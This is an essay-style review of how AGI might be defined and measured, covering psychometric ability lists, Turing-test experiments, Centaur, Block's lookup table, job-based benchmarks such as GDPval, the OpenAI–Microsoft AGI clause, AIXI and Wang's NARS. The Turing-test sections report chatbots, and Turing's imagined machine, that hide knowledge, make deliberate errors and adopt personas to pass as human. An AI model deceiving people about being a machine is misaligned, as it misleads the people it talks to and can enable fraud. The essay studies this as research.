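Factor analysis identifies abilities from differences in people's test scores. If everyone in a sample has an ability to the same degree, scores for it do not vary or correlate with anything, so no factor appears. CHC therefore describes the abilities in which people differ, which might not be the ones a mind needs most. For example, object permanence could never emerge as a factor from healthy adults' test scores because they all have it, yet it was among the weakest abilities of the AI systems tested in 2026.

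Critics can also question whether a test measures the same thing in a machine as in a person. Psychometricians, who study mental measurement, say a test has measurement invariance across two groups if members of both with the same ability can expect the same score. If the task is to put four nonsense words in alphabetical order, a person who has heard the words once has to hold them in mind while sorting them. A language model can usually consult the words throughout, as a person could if they were written on a card. A correct answer is therefore evidence about working memory in the person but about something else in the model.

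The mismatch can also make machines look worse. Software cuts text into chunks before a language model processes it, so the model does not receive individual letters as a reader does. Burnell and colleagues suggest that this causes some of the models' spelling mistakes, which in a person might point to poor literacy. Burnell and colleagues conclude that perceiving text directly is a separate ability with no exact human equivalent, so they include it in their taxonomy.

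The correlations may also have different causes in AI systems than in people. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies which found that the abilities of AI systems correlate strongly with the amount of computing used to train them. Larger models tend to be better at everything, which produces a kind of positive manifold, but the reasons may be unrelated to why some people score higher than others. The systems in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* had profiles of much the same shape and differed mainly in overall level. This resembles a general factor, but it could arise just because developers train similar models on similar data.

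Borrowing a theory from psychology also brings in its unresolved disputes, and psychologists disagree about both CHC and *g*. Hendrycks and colleagues cite published challenges to CHC but do not answer them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that arguments over whether language models have general intelligence have split along much the same lines as the older dispute about *g*.

Hendrycks and colleagues defend the list by arguing that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so a definition has to start with them. Psychologists have also spent decades designing tests that isolate one ability at a time, and such tests make it harder for a system to use strength in one ability to hide weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording the questions or using similar but new ones to guard against memorised answers.

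*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of rival definitions of AGI, credits the CHC approach with fixing its areas of ability in advance, so that a developer cannot look at a system's results and then drop the areas in which it failed. But the audit treats the weights and the adaptation of the tests to machines as later choices made specifically for AI, so the evidence for the theory does not extend to them. It also finds the definition unclear on whether a system that performs only when prompted should qualify.

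Burnell and colleagues claim less for their taxonomy, since they think it likely that some aspects of human cognition are irrelevant to machines and that machines will develop abilities outside the list. Besides factor analysis, they draw on brain imaging and studies of patients, which can reveal abilities that hardly vary among healthy people. For example, studies have shown that some patients who struggle to learn new facts can still learn new skills. This is evidence that human brains, though not necessarily machines, have separate systems for the two, whether or not people's scores for them correlate. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers have yet to establish how a weakness in each faculty would affect a machine's real-world performance.

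How much this matters depends on the list's purpose. If the aim is to check whether a machine can do the main things that an educated adult can do, its abilities need not be organised like a person's. A zero for memory storage is still informative, because a person or machine that could not remember yesterday would struggle in most jobs. But Hendrycks and colleagues also ask whether systems possess the abilities "underlying" human performance. To show that they do, the researchers would need evidence that a task draws on the same ability in people and machines. One way to get it would be to test many different systems and see whether scores on the working-memory tasks, for example, correlate with one another and predict how well each system handles new problems that require holding information in mind.

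## Human-like conversation and useful work

Researchers who draw up lists of abilities treat test results as evidence of something more general about a machine. Others define AGI by the results alone, requiring a machine to be either human-like or human-level. A human-like machine behaves as people do, including making mistakes, while a human-level machine achieves what people achieve, by any method. A pocket calculator is human-level at multiplication but not human-like. Wang's behaviour type covers human-like machines, and his capability type covers human-level ones.

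### Turing's imitation game

The mathematician Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to answer, so in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and has to work out which is the person. Both witnesses try to seem human.

In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks a witness to add 34,957 and 70,764. The witness pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105,621. The correct answer is 105,721, and forgetting to carry a 1 into the hundreds column would produce this mistake. Turing expected a machine built for the game to make errors on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine.

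Turing treated passing his test as sufficient for a machine to count as thinking, but not necessary. He considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what people do, and called it a very strong one. He answered, in a line Wang quotes, that if a machine can play the game well, "we need not be troubled by this objection". Wang finds it ironic that the public has widely taken the test as the definition of AI.

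### Machines that pass

Jones and Bergen (2026) tried the game on several chatbots in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They first circulated their results in 2025. They recruited 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played four rounds as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person.

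The language models received one of two prompts. The basic prompt told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and included the rules of the game and some recent news. The persona prompt added instructions to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, the researchers also tested ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

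The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human, across 1,023 games.

| System | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

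A machine would win half its games if interrogators could only guess. Among students, Llama with the persona won close enough to half that the difference could have been chance. GPT-4.5 with the persona won significantly more than half, so interrogators chose it as the human more often than they chose the real person. The interrogators' success against ELIZA makes it unlikely that results near 50 per cent came from a lack of effort.

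Five minutes is a short time, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute games. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games and Llama 56 per cent, while ELIZA won 17 per cent.

Turing set a lower bar. He predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. A machine would fulfil that prediction by winning at least 30 per cent of its games, and GPT-4.5 and Llama did so overall even with the basic prompt.

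The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Jones and Bergen do not think this invalidates the result, since every program needs some instructions. But the basic prompt had already told the model its goal, and the model could not work out for itself how to seem human. The human witnesses received no such coaching, and the researchers suggest that the witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play a shy 19-year-old.

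Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent, whereas Turing had imagined questions about chess and poetry. They mostly explained their choices by citing a witness's writing style or the flow of the conversation. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a human, so a language model had to leave much of its knowledge out of its answers, just as Turing's machine had to make mistakes in arithmetic.

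Jones and Bergen conclude that the game measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human. This explains how a machine can seem more human than real people. It also weakens Turing's claim that passing is sufficient, at least for short games with untrained interrogators, because a few minutes of small talk don't test most intellectual abilities. Expert interrogators with several hours could provide much better evidence.

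Smaller studies also need careful interpretation. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges played 36 games in Finnish against a language model. The researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder, but the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. With so few games, judges who are normally right about twice as often as they are wrong could still have produced this result.

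### Centaur: predicting choices without sharing limits

Psychology experiments record human behaviour in much more detail than a chat does. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) used such records to build Centaur, a model meant to predict what people will do in any experiment that can be described in words. They rewrote 160 experiments as text, covering 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. Some experiments tested memory, and others asked people to choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. The team then trained a version of Llama to predict each participant's next choice.

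They kept back a tenth of the participants for testing and scored each model by the probability it gave to these people's choices. On average, Centaur gave them a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the original Llama and 57 per cent for models that psychologists had developed for particular tasks. (These figures are geometric means, converted from the published scores of 0.44, 0.58 and 0.56.) Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

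Centaur's training data included a game about spaceships looking for treasure, and the model could still predict people's choices when the same game was about magic carpets. When it played a slot-machine game by itself, it scored an average of 54.1 points, close to the human average of 52.8.

Binz and colleagues call this a step towards the unified theory of cognition that Newell wanted. Their critics, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues, tested whether Centaur shares human limits, as O'Grady (2025) reported in the *Science* news story *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people can usually remember about seven. When prompted, it could also give a reaction time of one millisecond, far faster than any person's.

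Other critics, Liu and Ding (2025), tested what Centaur's predictions depend on in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* by changing the text it received for four of the tasks it predicted best. When they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J", Centaur did not follow the order and still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When they left only the list of earlier choices, Centaur still outperformed the specialised models on two tasks.

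Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns and does not really understand instructions. The "J" test is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The text still showed a participant choosing other letters, so a good predictor would have reason to expect the participant to keep doing so. The list of bare choices is more revealing, because it shows that a model can outscore a psychological theory on some tasks without knowing what the task is. However, Centaur predicted better with the full text, so it was using more than these patterns.

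Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, found that other language models could predict choices in the treasure game about as well as Centaur when simply given information about the game's structure. They warn against inferring that two systems share a mechanism because their outputs match. Musslick (2025) points out that a simulator doesn't need to share the mechanism. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. Centaur falls short even as a simulator, because it does not reliably reproduce the patterns people show in experiments.

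The digit test is a problem even for someone who cares only about behaviour, because people forget the eighth digit and a machine that remembers 256 digits does not behave like them. Centaur resembles people over a certain range of experiments, but not over a wider one. By the human-level standard, however, a better memory would count in its favour.

### Block's lookup table

Suppose a machine passed a much stricter Turing test, with an expert interrogator and no detectable difference from a person. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that it might still have no intelligence at all. His argument goes like this:

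1. A test of fixed length allows only a finite number of typed conversations.
2. Programmers could in principle write down every such conversation in which the machine's side makes sense.
3. When the interrogator types a message, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins the same way and copies its next line. After each new message, it finds one that matches the whole conversation so far.
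4. The machine's replies always make sense, so it passes.
5. The machine does nothing except look up lines. Block wrote that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that the intelligence we see belongs to its programmers.
6. Being able to hold a sensible conversation is therefore not enough for intelligence, which also depends on how a system produces its replies.

Block's machine stores its answers in advance, like a scrap of paper that says "27 × 14 = 378", but it is huge because it needs a reply for every sequence of messages that the interrogator might send. The games that Jones and Bergen ran give some idea of its size. A typical five-minute conversation contained eight messages, about four of them from the interrogator.

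Suppose each message is 40 characters long. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that ordinary English carries about one bit of information per character, which gives roughly 2⁴⁰ plausible messages, or a trillion. The number of sequences of four is

(2⁴⁰)⁴ = 2¹⁶⁰ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁴⁸

If each reply took 40 bits and each bit took one atom, the table would need nearly half the atoms in the Earth. A typical 15-minute conversation had 22 messages, 11 of them from the interrogator. A table covering those 11 would need about 3 × 10¹³² entries, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

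Even this table would not cover an interrogator who types nonsense, which was one of the more successful strategies in Jones and Bergen's experiment. Messages could be up to 300 characters long, so with 95 characters on the keyboard, there are about 10⁵⁹³ possible messages and 10²³⁷³ possible sequences of four messages.

Nobody could build such a machine, so it may seem irrelevant that it would pass the Turing test. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber developed this reply in 2007. He argued that any real machine that can talk sensibly for long enough must use a method far more compact than a list, so passing the test is good evidence of a general ability.

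Block had expected the objection. He was arguing against a claim about what intelligence is, and such a claim has to hold in imaginary cases too. If intelligence meant the ability to converse sensibly, the lookup machine would be intelligent in any universe big enough to hold it. Most people find that conclusion absurd, though someone could accept it.

The argument therefore works against defining intelligence as behaviour, but behaviour is still useful as evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on what else we know about the machine, including whether it could have stored the answers. A partial table is possible. If most interrogators start by asking how someone's day is going, a few thousand prepared replies could cover much of a short chat, and ELIZA fooled nearly a quarter of interrogators with much less. Longer tests with less predictable questions make this trick harder.

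### Levels of AGI

An employer who wants a translation or a tax return usually doesn't care whether the machine could pass for a person. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind took this approach in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They reviewed nine earlier definitions and case studies, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts, and settled on six principles:

1. A definition should concern what a system can do, not the processes by which it does it.
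2. It should measure both generality and performance.
3. It should cover cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill, but need not require physical ones.
4. A system that could do a task should count even if nobody has put it to work, because the obstacles may be legal or ethical.
5. The tasks should be ones that people value in real life, whether for economic, social or artistic reasons.
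6. A definition should describe stages on the way to AGI as well as the end point.

The first principle means that a machine need not be conscious or think as people do. This keeps vague terms such as "consciousness" out of the definition, as Wang also advises. According to *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), however, Morris and colleagues accept that processes might become relevant to future definitions if researchers learn to observe them inside a model.

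The second principle leads to a grid with rows for levels of performance and columns that separate narrow systems from general ones. The examples reflect the views of Morris and colleagues in 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | | Calculator software | People doing online piecework through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging | Like an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Early rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
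| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

The framework compares a machine with people who have the relevant skill. A machine that writes passable Finnish does better than most of the world's adults, but to count as competent it has to match a typical person who knows Finnish. Burnell and colleagues use a broad sample of adults instead, so the same percentile can represent very different levels of ability in the two frameworks.

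Morris and colleagues put the calculator under "No AI" in their grid, although it multiplies better than any person and so, on performance alone, should be a superhuman narrow system. Their classification fits common usage, but it can't be derived from measuring how well the calculator multiplies. It requires considering how the calculator works, or simply deciding that multiplication doesn't need intelligence.

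The two columns are also crude, because a system that can do a third of office jobs has to share a column either with a chess program or with a system that can do nearly all of those jobs. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) instead propose five levels of generality, the fourth of which requires success in most areas of human cognitive work.

### Jobs as the measure

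OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The computer scientist Nils Nilsson had proposed a similar "employment test" in 2005, in which AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. The share of jobs they can do acceptably measures progress towards human-level AI.

OpenAI's standard is harder to meet because it requires better work than people do, while Nilsson required only acceptable work. Nilsson also wanted general-purpose systems that could be taught new jobs, so that engineers would not have to build a program for each one. OpenAI's charter mentions only autonomy, so a collection of separate programs might satisfy it.

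Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that using economic value as the measure reduces complicated scientific and social questions to a single economic one. Looking after children, for example, earns a wage when they are someone else's but not when they are one's own. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by including tasks with social or artistic value, but then someone has to decide how much each task counts.

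#### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) attempts to measure paid work directly. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and software developers, in nine large sectors of the American economy, and focuses on jobs that people do mainly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or preparing a care plan. A typical task took a person about seven hours.

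The designers graded a system by giving an expert in the same occupation two pieces of work, one from a professional and one from the machine, without saying which was which. The expert picked the better one or called it a tie. Much of the published comparison used a subset of 220 tasks, five for each occupation.

Claude Opus 4.1 performed best in the original study, winning or tying nearly 48 per cent of comparisons, while GPT-5 won or tied about 39 per cent. OpenAI later tested its own newer models on its own benchmark and reported 71 per cent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83 per cent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

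The closest equivalent to a score of 83 per cent is a percentile, not the share of jobs a machine can do. A system that beats a randomly chosen professional half the time is at about the 50th percentile of those professionals, which is the "competent" level in Morris and colleagues' grid. On that reading, GPT-5.4 would fall between competent and expert on these tasks, though counting ties as successes overstates its performance.

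The tasks are also more clearly defined than the jobs they come from. In the main version of the test, the machine gets its instructions and files at the start and hands in one piece of work. A lawyer also has to find out what the client wants, notice when a document is missing and remember what the other side said last month. GDPval is therefore good evidence of how well a machine can produce finished documents, but much weaker evidence of whether it could do the whole job.

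### AGI in a contract

The definition of AGI had direct financial consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early investor. Their original arrangement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI reached AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement between the companies, OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems capable of earning the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

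A profit threshold like this is exact, but it is far from what people usually mean by AGI. Profits depend on prices, competitors and costs as well as on what a machine can do. If a rival released an equally good system for free, the first system might stop being AGI by this test without any change to its abilities. A narrow system that discovered valuable drugs could also pass this test.

The companies changed the procedure in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel did so, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models would last until 2032, even for models built after AGI. The announcement did not include a definition of AGI for the panel to apply.

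OpenAI and Microsoft revised the terms again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030, up to a total limit, however far its technology advances. Microsoft keeps its licence to the models until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. When the payments end therefore depends on a date and a sum of money, which are much easier to verify than AGI.

### Does a list of tasks define anything?

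Wang's two objections to the capability type also apply to lists of jobs: it is unclear why some tasks need intelligence and others don't, and a list of what only people can do shrinks as machines improve.

The first objection is hard to deny, because employers pay for work they want done, whether or not it takes intelligence. In the early 1940s, "computer" was still a job title for people who did calculations, so by Nilsson's test an electronic calculator would have been a small step towards human-level AI. Wang adds that people don't usually consider it intelligent to solve a problem by trying every possibility, even when this works perfectly.

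Supporters of the employment test can reply that even if no single job requires intelligence, no machine could do nearly all jobs without it. This is much like Shieber's reply to Block, in that a wide enough range of tasks would rule out a store of ready-made solutions. But the argument works only if one system does all the jobs without special engineering for each. A company might do well on the 44 occupations in GDPval by building a separate program for each, and the scores alone would not distinguish those programs from a single general system. Nilsson's requirement that systems be teachable would distinguish them, as would Morris and colleagues' requirement that a general system be able to learn new skills. In both cases, though, the system seems intelligent because it can learn, and the list of jobs is only a way to check for that ability.

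The second objection is easier to answer if the list of jobs has a date. Someone can list the jobs that people did in 2025 and keep counting them after machines take them over. OpenAI's charter doesn't fix a date, and the value of work changes as machines do more of it. Suppose an economy has 100 jobs with equal pay, and machines learn to do 60 of them very cheaply. Those 60 jobs used to be most of the economically valuable work, but their price may now fall so far that nearly all the money goes to the 40 jobs that only people can do. Measured by the new prices, the machines do hardly any valuable work, so learning those jobs would seem to have moved them further from AGI. A fixed list avoids this problem but gradually goes out of date as the economy changes.

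These two objections may not matter to someone who has to plan for the effects of AI. A government that wants to know how many accountants will need retraining has to know what machines can do, how well and at what cost, but not whether they are intelligent. Jones and Bergen argue that machines able to pass as human could also be used for fraud or misinformation. Fraud victims lose their money whether or not the machine understood the conversation. Burnell and colleagues also argue that policymakers need measurements of progress to govern AI well.

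How a system works still matters to planners when they have to predict what it will do outside the test. Centaur predicted people's choices well in many experiments, but a researcher who relied on it to find out how many digits people can remember would get an absurd answer, and could not have predicted this from its average score. A machine that writes good legal briefs from complete files may likewise fail when a file is missing, and knowing how it works could help an employer foresee this.

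The planner's argument is also a weak reason to keep the word "AGI". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to replace it with several specific goals, and a planner could do the same. Separate figures for accounting, nursing and customer service are more useful to a labour ministry than an announcement that machines can do "most" work, because the same total could hide very different effects on each occupation.

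## General principles of intelligence

Some researchers define intelligence as a single principle that could apply equally to a person, a crow or a computer. These definitions belong to Wang's principle type. They are meant to avoid the problems with lists of jobs, which go out of date, and tests of imitation, which favour machines that copy human habits. They are so abstract that the main decision is what to leave out. Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter leave out the time and memory a system uses, whereas Wang thinks intelligence consists of coping with too little time and knowledge.

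### Reward in every computable environment

Legg and Hutter surveyed about 70 definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they reduced these to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then expressed that definition as a formula.

In their setting, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. The guess is the action, how the coins land is the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which wins half the time. A better agent also notices when the coins are biased and changes its guess. Because the agent learns the goal from the reward, the goal can differ between environments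 and the agent doesn't need language to learn it.

The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any such history.
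- E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of program.

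There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns does better on average under this weighting.

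Specialised systems score badly under Legg and Hutter's definition. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a lot of reward in one environment, which has a small weight because it is fairly complex, and little reward anywhere else. Legg and Hutter argue that a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. A pocket calculator would score badly for the same reason as Deep Blue, so it wouldn't count as superhuman under this definition, whether or not multiplication needs intelligence. Nobody knows how well a person would score, but Legg and Hutter suspect it might not be much better than some learning programs, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

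### AIXI, the perfect agent

The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described earlier. It chooses each action in four steps:

1. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and starts by giving each one the weight 2^(−K(μ)).
2. It updates these weights to fit what it has observed so far, so that hypotheses which predicted badly lose influence.
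3. It works out how much reward each possible course of action would bring, averaged over all the hypotheses.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan, observes what happens and starts again.

If AIXI were shown 2, 4, 6, 8 and rewarded for predicting the next number, it would probably answer 10. It would still give a little weight to the formula that predicts 58, and would switch to that formula if 58 appeared.

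Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Finding the shortest program that produces a given result requires knowing which shorter programs eventually stop, and Turing proved that no general method can determine this. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, showed that even a program that could keep revising its answer forever is not guaranteed to settle on the action AIXI would take. Such a program can eventually settle on the actions of an agent that is almost as good, but no observer could tell when it had.

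Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity, and no finite set of tests can confirm that. If they defined randomness as passing certain tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them. Legg and Hutter think researchers should likewise define the ideal first and then look for ways to approximate it.

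AIXI's hypotheses also exclude any world that contains AIXI itself or another AIXI, because every hypothesis is computable and AIXI is not. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) tries to extend the theory to agents that are part of their own environment.

### Simple in which language?

The length of a program depends on the programming language. A reference machine is an idealised computer that runs programs in one language. Suppose there are only three environments and two agents, A and B.

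| Environment | A's reward | B's reward | K in the first language | K in the second language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2 | 5 |
| Auction | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3 | 3 |
| Maze | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5 | 2 |

In the first language, which perhaps has a built-in command for shuffling cards, the weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. The scores are

A: 0.9/4 + 0.2/8 + 0.2/32 ≈ 0.256

B: 0.2/4 + 0.8/8 + 0.9/32 ≈ 0.178

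In the second language, mazes have short descriptions and card games have long ones, so the first and last weights swap. A now scores 0.103 and B scores 0.331, so B ranks as more intelligent even though neither agent has changed.

A theorem limits how much the choice of language can change K. Any program in one language will run in another if an interpreter comes with it, so switching languages adds at most the length of the interpreter. An extra 20 bits hardly matter for a program of a million bits. But each bit changes a weight by a factor of two, so 20 bits can change it by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter admitted that the relative intelligence of two agents could depend on the reference machine. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machine was simple.

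*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the choice of language for describing environments can make AIXI keep to almost any fixed policy. The paper constructs a language that gives a very short description to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. An agent using this language therefore starts out nearly certain that it is in such an environment. Its observations can't correct this belief while it follows the policy, because the normal environment and the punishing one look identical until it departs.

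If the agent gives the punishing world 99 per cent of the weight and rewards range from 0 to 1, breaking the habit can bring an expected reward of at most 0.01, so the agent will keep to any habit that yields more. Leike and Hutter give the example of a habit of predicting every third bit of a sequence correctly and the rest incorrectly. AIXI never tries anything else, even though its average reward is one third and tossing a coin would average one half.

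An AIXI built with one language can therefore get close to the lowest possible score in another. Leike and Hutter also prove that any behaviour a computer could follow, including doing nothing, gets nearly the highest possible score in some language. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

Nobody would choose such a contrived language, but a theory that claims to be free of human bias needs a general rule for excluding it. Markus Müller looked for a natural choice by imagining machines that simulate one another, where a shorter interpreter makes a simulation more likely, and asking which machines would dominate in the long run. He found that the process never stabilizes.

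Another suggestion is to accept only machines that can run one another's programs using short interpreters. In the example, the machine that makes AIXI stick to its habit needs only 7 extra bits to run programs written for an ordinary machine. To run that machine's programs, an ordinary machine needs an interpreter that also describes the habit, so the rule would exclude complicated habits more easily than simple ones such as doing nothing. Someone would also have to choose the first machine to compare the others with.

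Another approach is to change the agent. Tor Lattimore designed a version that makes itself explore, and in the long run it does well on average whatever the language. But it has to try actions that it believes are very likely to be disastrous. It can also meet this long-run standard by falling into a trap where nothing it does makes any difference, because every strategy is then equally good. In the forum thread *aixi can be arbitrarily bad*, one commenter objects that an agent with sensible initial beliefs would explore enough without being forced. This seems right, but it assumes we can already tell sensible initial beliefs from bad ones. Even if exploration fixes the agent, the intelligence score still depends on the language.

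Leike and Hutter's examples are worst cases. They show that the choice of language can matter a great deal, but not that ordinary programming languages would rank real agents very differently. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) accepts this dependence and proposes drawing test games from a language suited to describing games. The resulting score measures intelligence relative to the chosen family of games. The language, like the ten equally weighted components in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, determines how much each kind of success counts.

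### Adaptation with too little knowledge and time

For Wang, intelligence is a system's ability to adapt despite having insufficient knowledge and resources. Knowledge is insufficient when the system doesn't know a procedure that is sure to solve its problem. Resources are insufficient when it can't afford to carry out the procedure, usually for lack of time. Wang breaks this situation down into three conditions:

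- The system is finite. Its speed and memory stay roughly constant, so it has to decide how to use them.
- It works in real time. New tasks can arrive at any moment, and an answer loses value the longer it takes.
- It is open. It accepts any task or information that it can take in, even if the information contradicts its beliefs or the task is beyond its present skills.

A pocket calculator has a finite memory but is neither open nor under time pressure in this sense. It accepts only the kinds of calculation its designers planned for and finishes each one by a fixed method.

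The open condition separates Wang's view from the economist Herbert Simon's better-known idea of bounded rationality, which is about making reasonable choices with limited information and time. Limited resources may be enough for easy jobs, so a system could cope by turning down all the hard ones, which Wang doesn't allow.

He defines adaptation as using past experience to predict the future and to decide where to direct effort. An attempt counts as adaptation even if it fails. Legg and Hutter take a similar view and illustrate it with a game. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Saying yes wins the note, except in the thirteenth round, when the questioner shoots anyone who says it. An intelligent player will have learned to say yes by then and will be shot, while someone who has failed to notice the pattern may survive by luck. Under both definitions,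 intelligence depends on whether the player's choices fit the available evidence.

Wang (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence*, treats a fixed ability, however impressive, as the opposite of intelligence. Wang distinguishes what a system can do from what it can learn to do, and argues that a measure of intelligence should track how far and how fast a system's abilities change. A fixed set of problems works fairly well for comparing people, because they start life with similar abilities and the better problem solver has probably learned more, but a programmer can build a machine that solves the same problems without ever learning anything.

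### How NARS reasons

Wang's own system, NARS (the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), puts this definition into practice. It uses a set of general rules, each for one small step of reasoning, instead of a separate algorithm for each type of problem. It selects each step while it is running.

NARS assigns a priority to every task and belief in its memory. It tends to pick those with high priorities, combines them using whichever rules apply, and stores the results as new beliefs or smaller tasks. It then adjusts the priorities based on the results. Its memory is finite, so it removes items whose priority has fallen too low. Because it works in real time, it can report its best answer so far and improve on it later if time allows. The same question may get a different answer later, since the system's beliefs and priorities will have changed.

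The open condition means that any belief may turn out to be wrong, so NARS records how much evidence it has for each one. It does this with two numbers. If *w* is the number of relevant cases, *w*⁺ the number that support the belief, and *k* a constant, then

frequency = *w*⁺ / *w*

confidence = *w* / (*w* + *k*)

Suppose NARS has data on four swans, three of them white. With *k* = 1, its belief that swans are white has a frequency of 3/4 = 0.75 and a confidence of 4/5 = 0.8. With 300 white swans out of 400, the frequency would be the same but the confidence would be about 0.998.

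Confidence measures how little new evidence could change the frequency. After one more swan, the frequency in the first example will be either 3/5 or 4/5. This range is 0.2 wide, which is 1 minus the confidence. The second frequency could hardly change. Confidence never reaches 1, so NARS can always revise a belief. If a second source reports that only one of six swans was white, NARS can pool the evidence to get 4 white swans out of 10, a frequency of 0.4 with a confidence of about 0.91.

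The rules also give their conclusions different amounts of confidence. Suppose NARS has the beliefs that swans are birds and that birds lay eggs, each with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. It can deduce that swans lay eggs with a confidence of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If it instead has the beliefs that swans are birds and that swans swim, with the same values, it can tentatively infer that birds swim, but swans are only one kind of bird. NARS counts swans as 0.81 of a case, which gives the conclusion a confidence of 0.81/1.81, or about 0.45.

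Wang says that these numbers are not probabilities, though probability theory can also distinguish 3 out of 4 from 300 out of 400, by assigning a probability to each possible proportion of white swans. The more important difference is that probability theory requires all of a system's beliefs to be consistent. Checking this takes more time than a system like NARS has, so NARS tolerates contradictions and deals with them as it finds them.

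### Do limits belong in the definition?

Legg and Hutter call the resource limits in Wang's definition "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if every real machine has limited resources, a definition doesn't need to mention the limits. And if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain is smaller.

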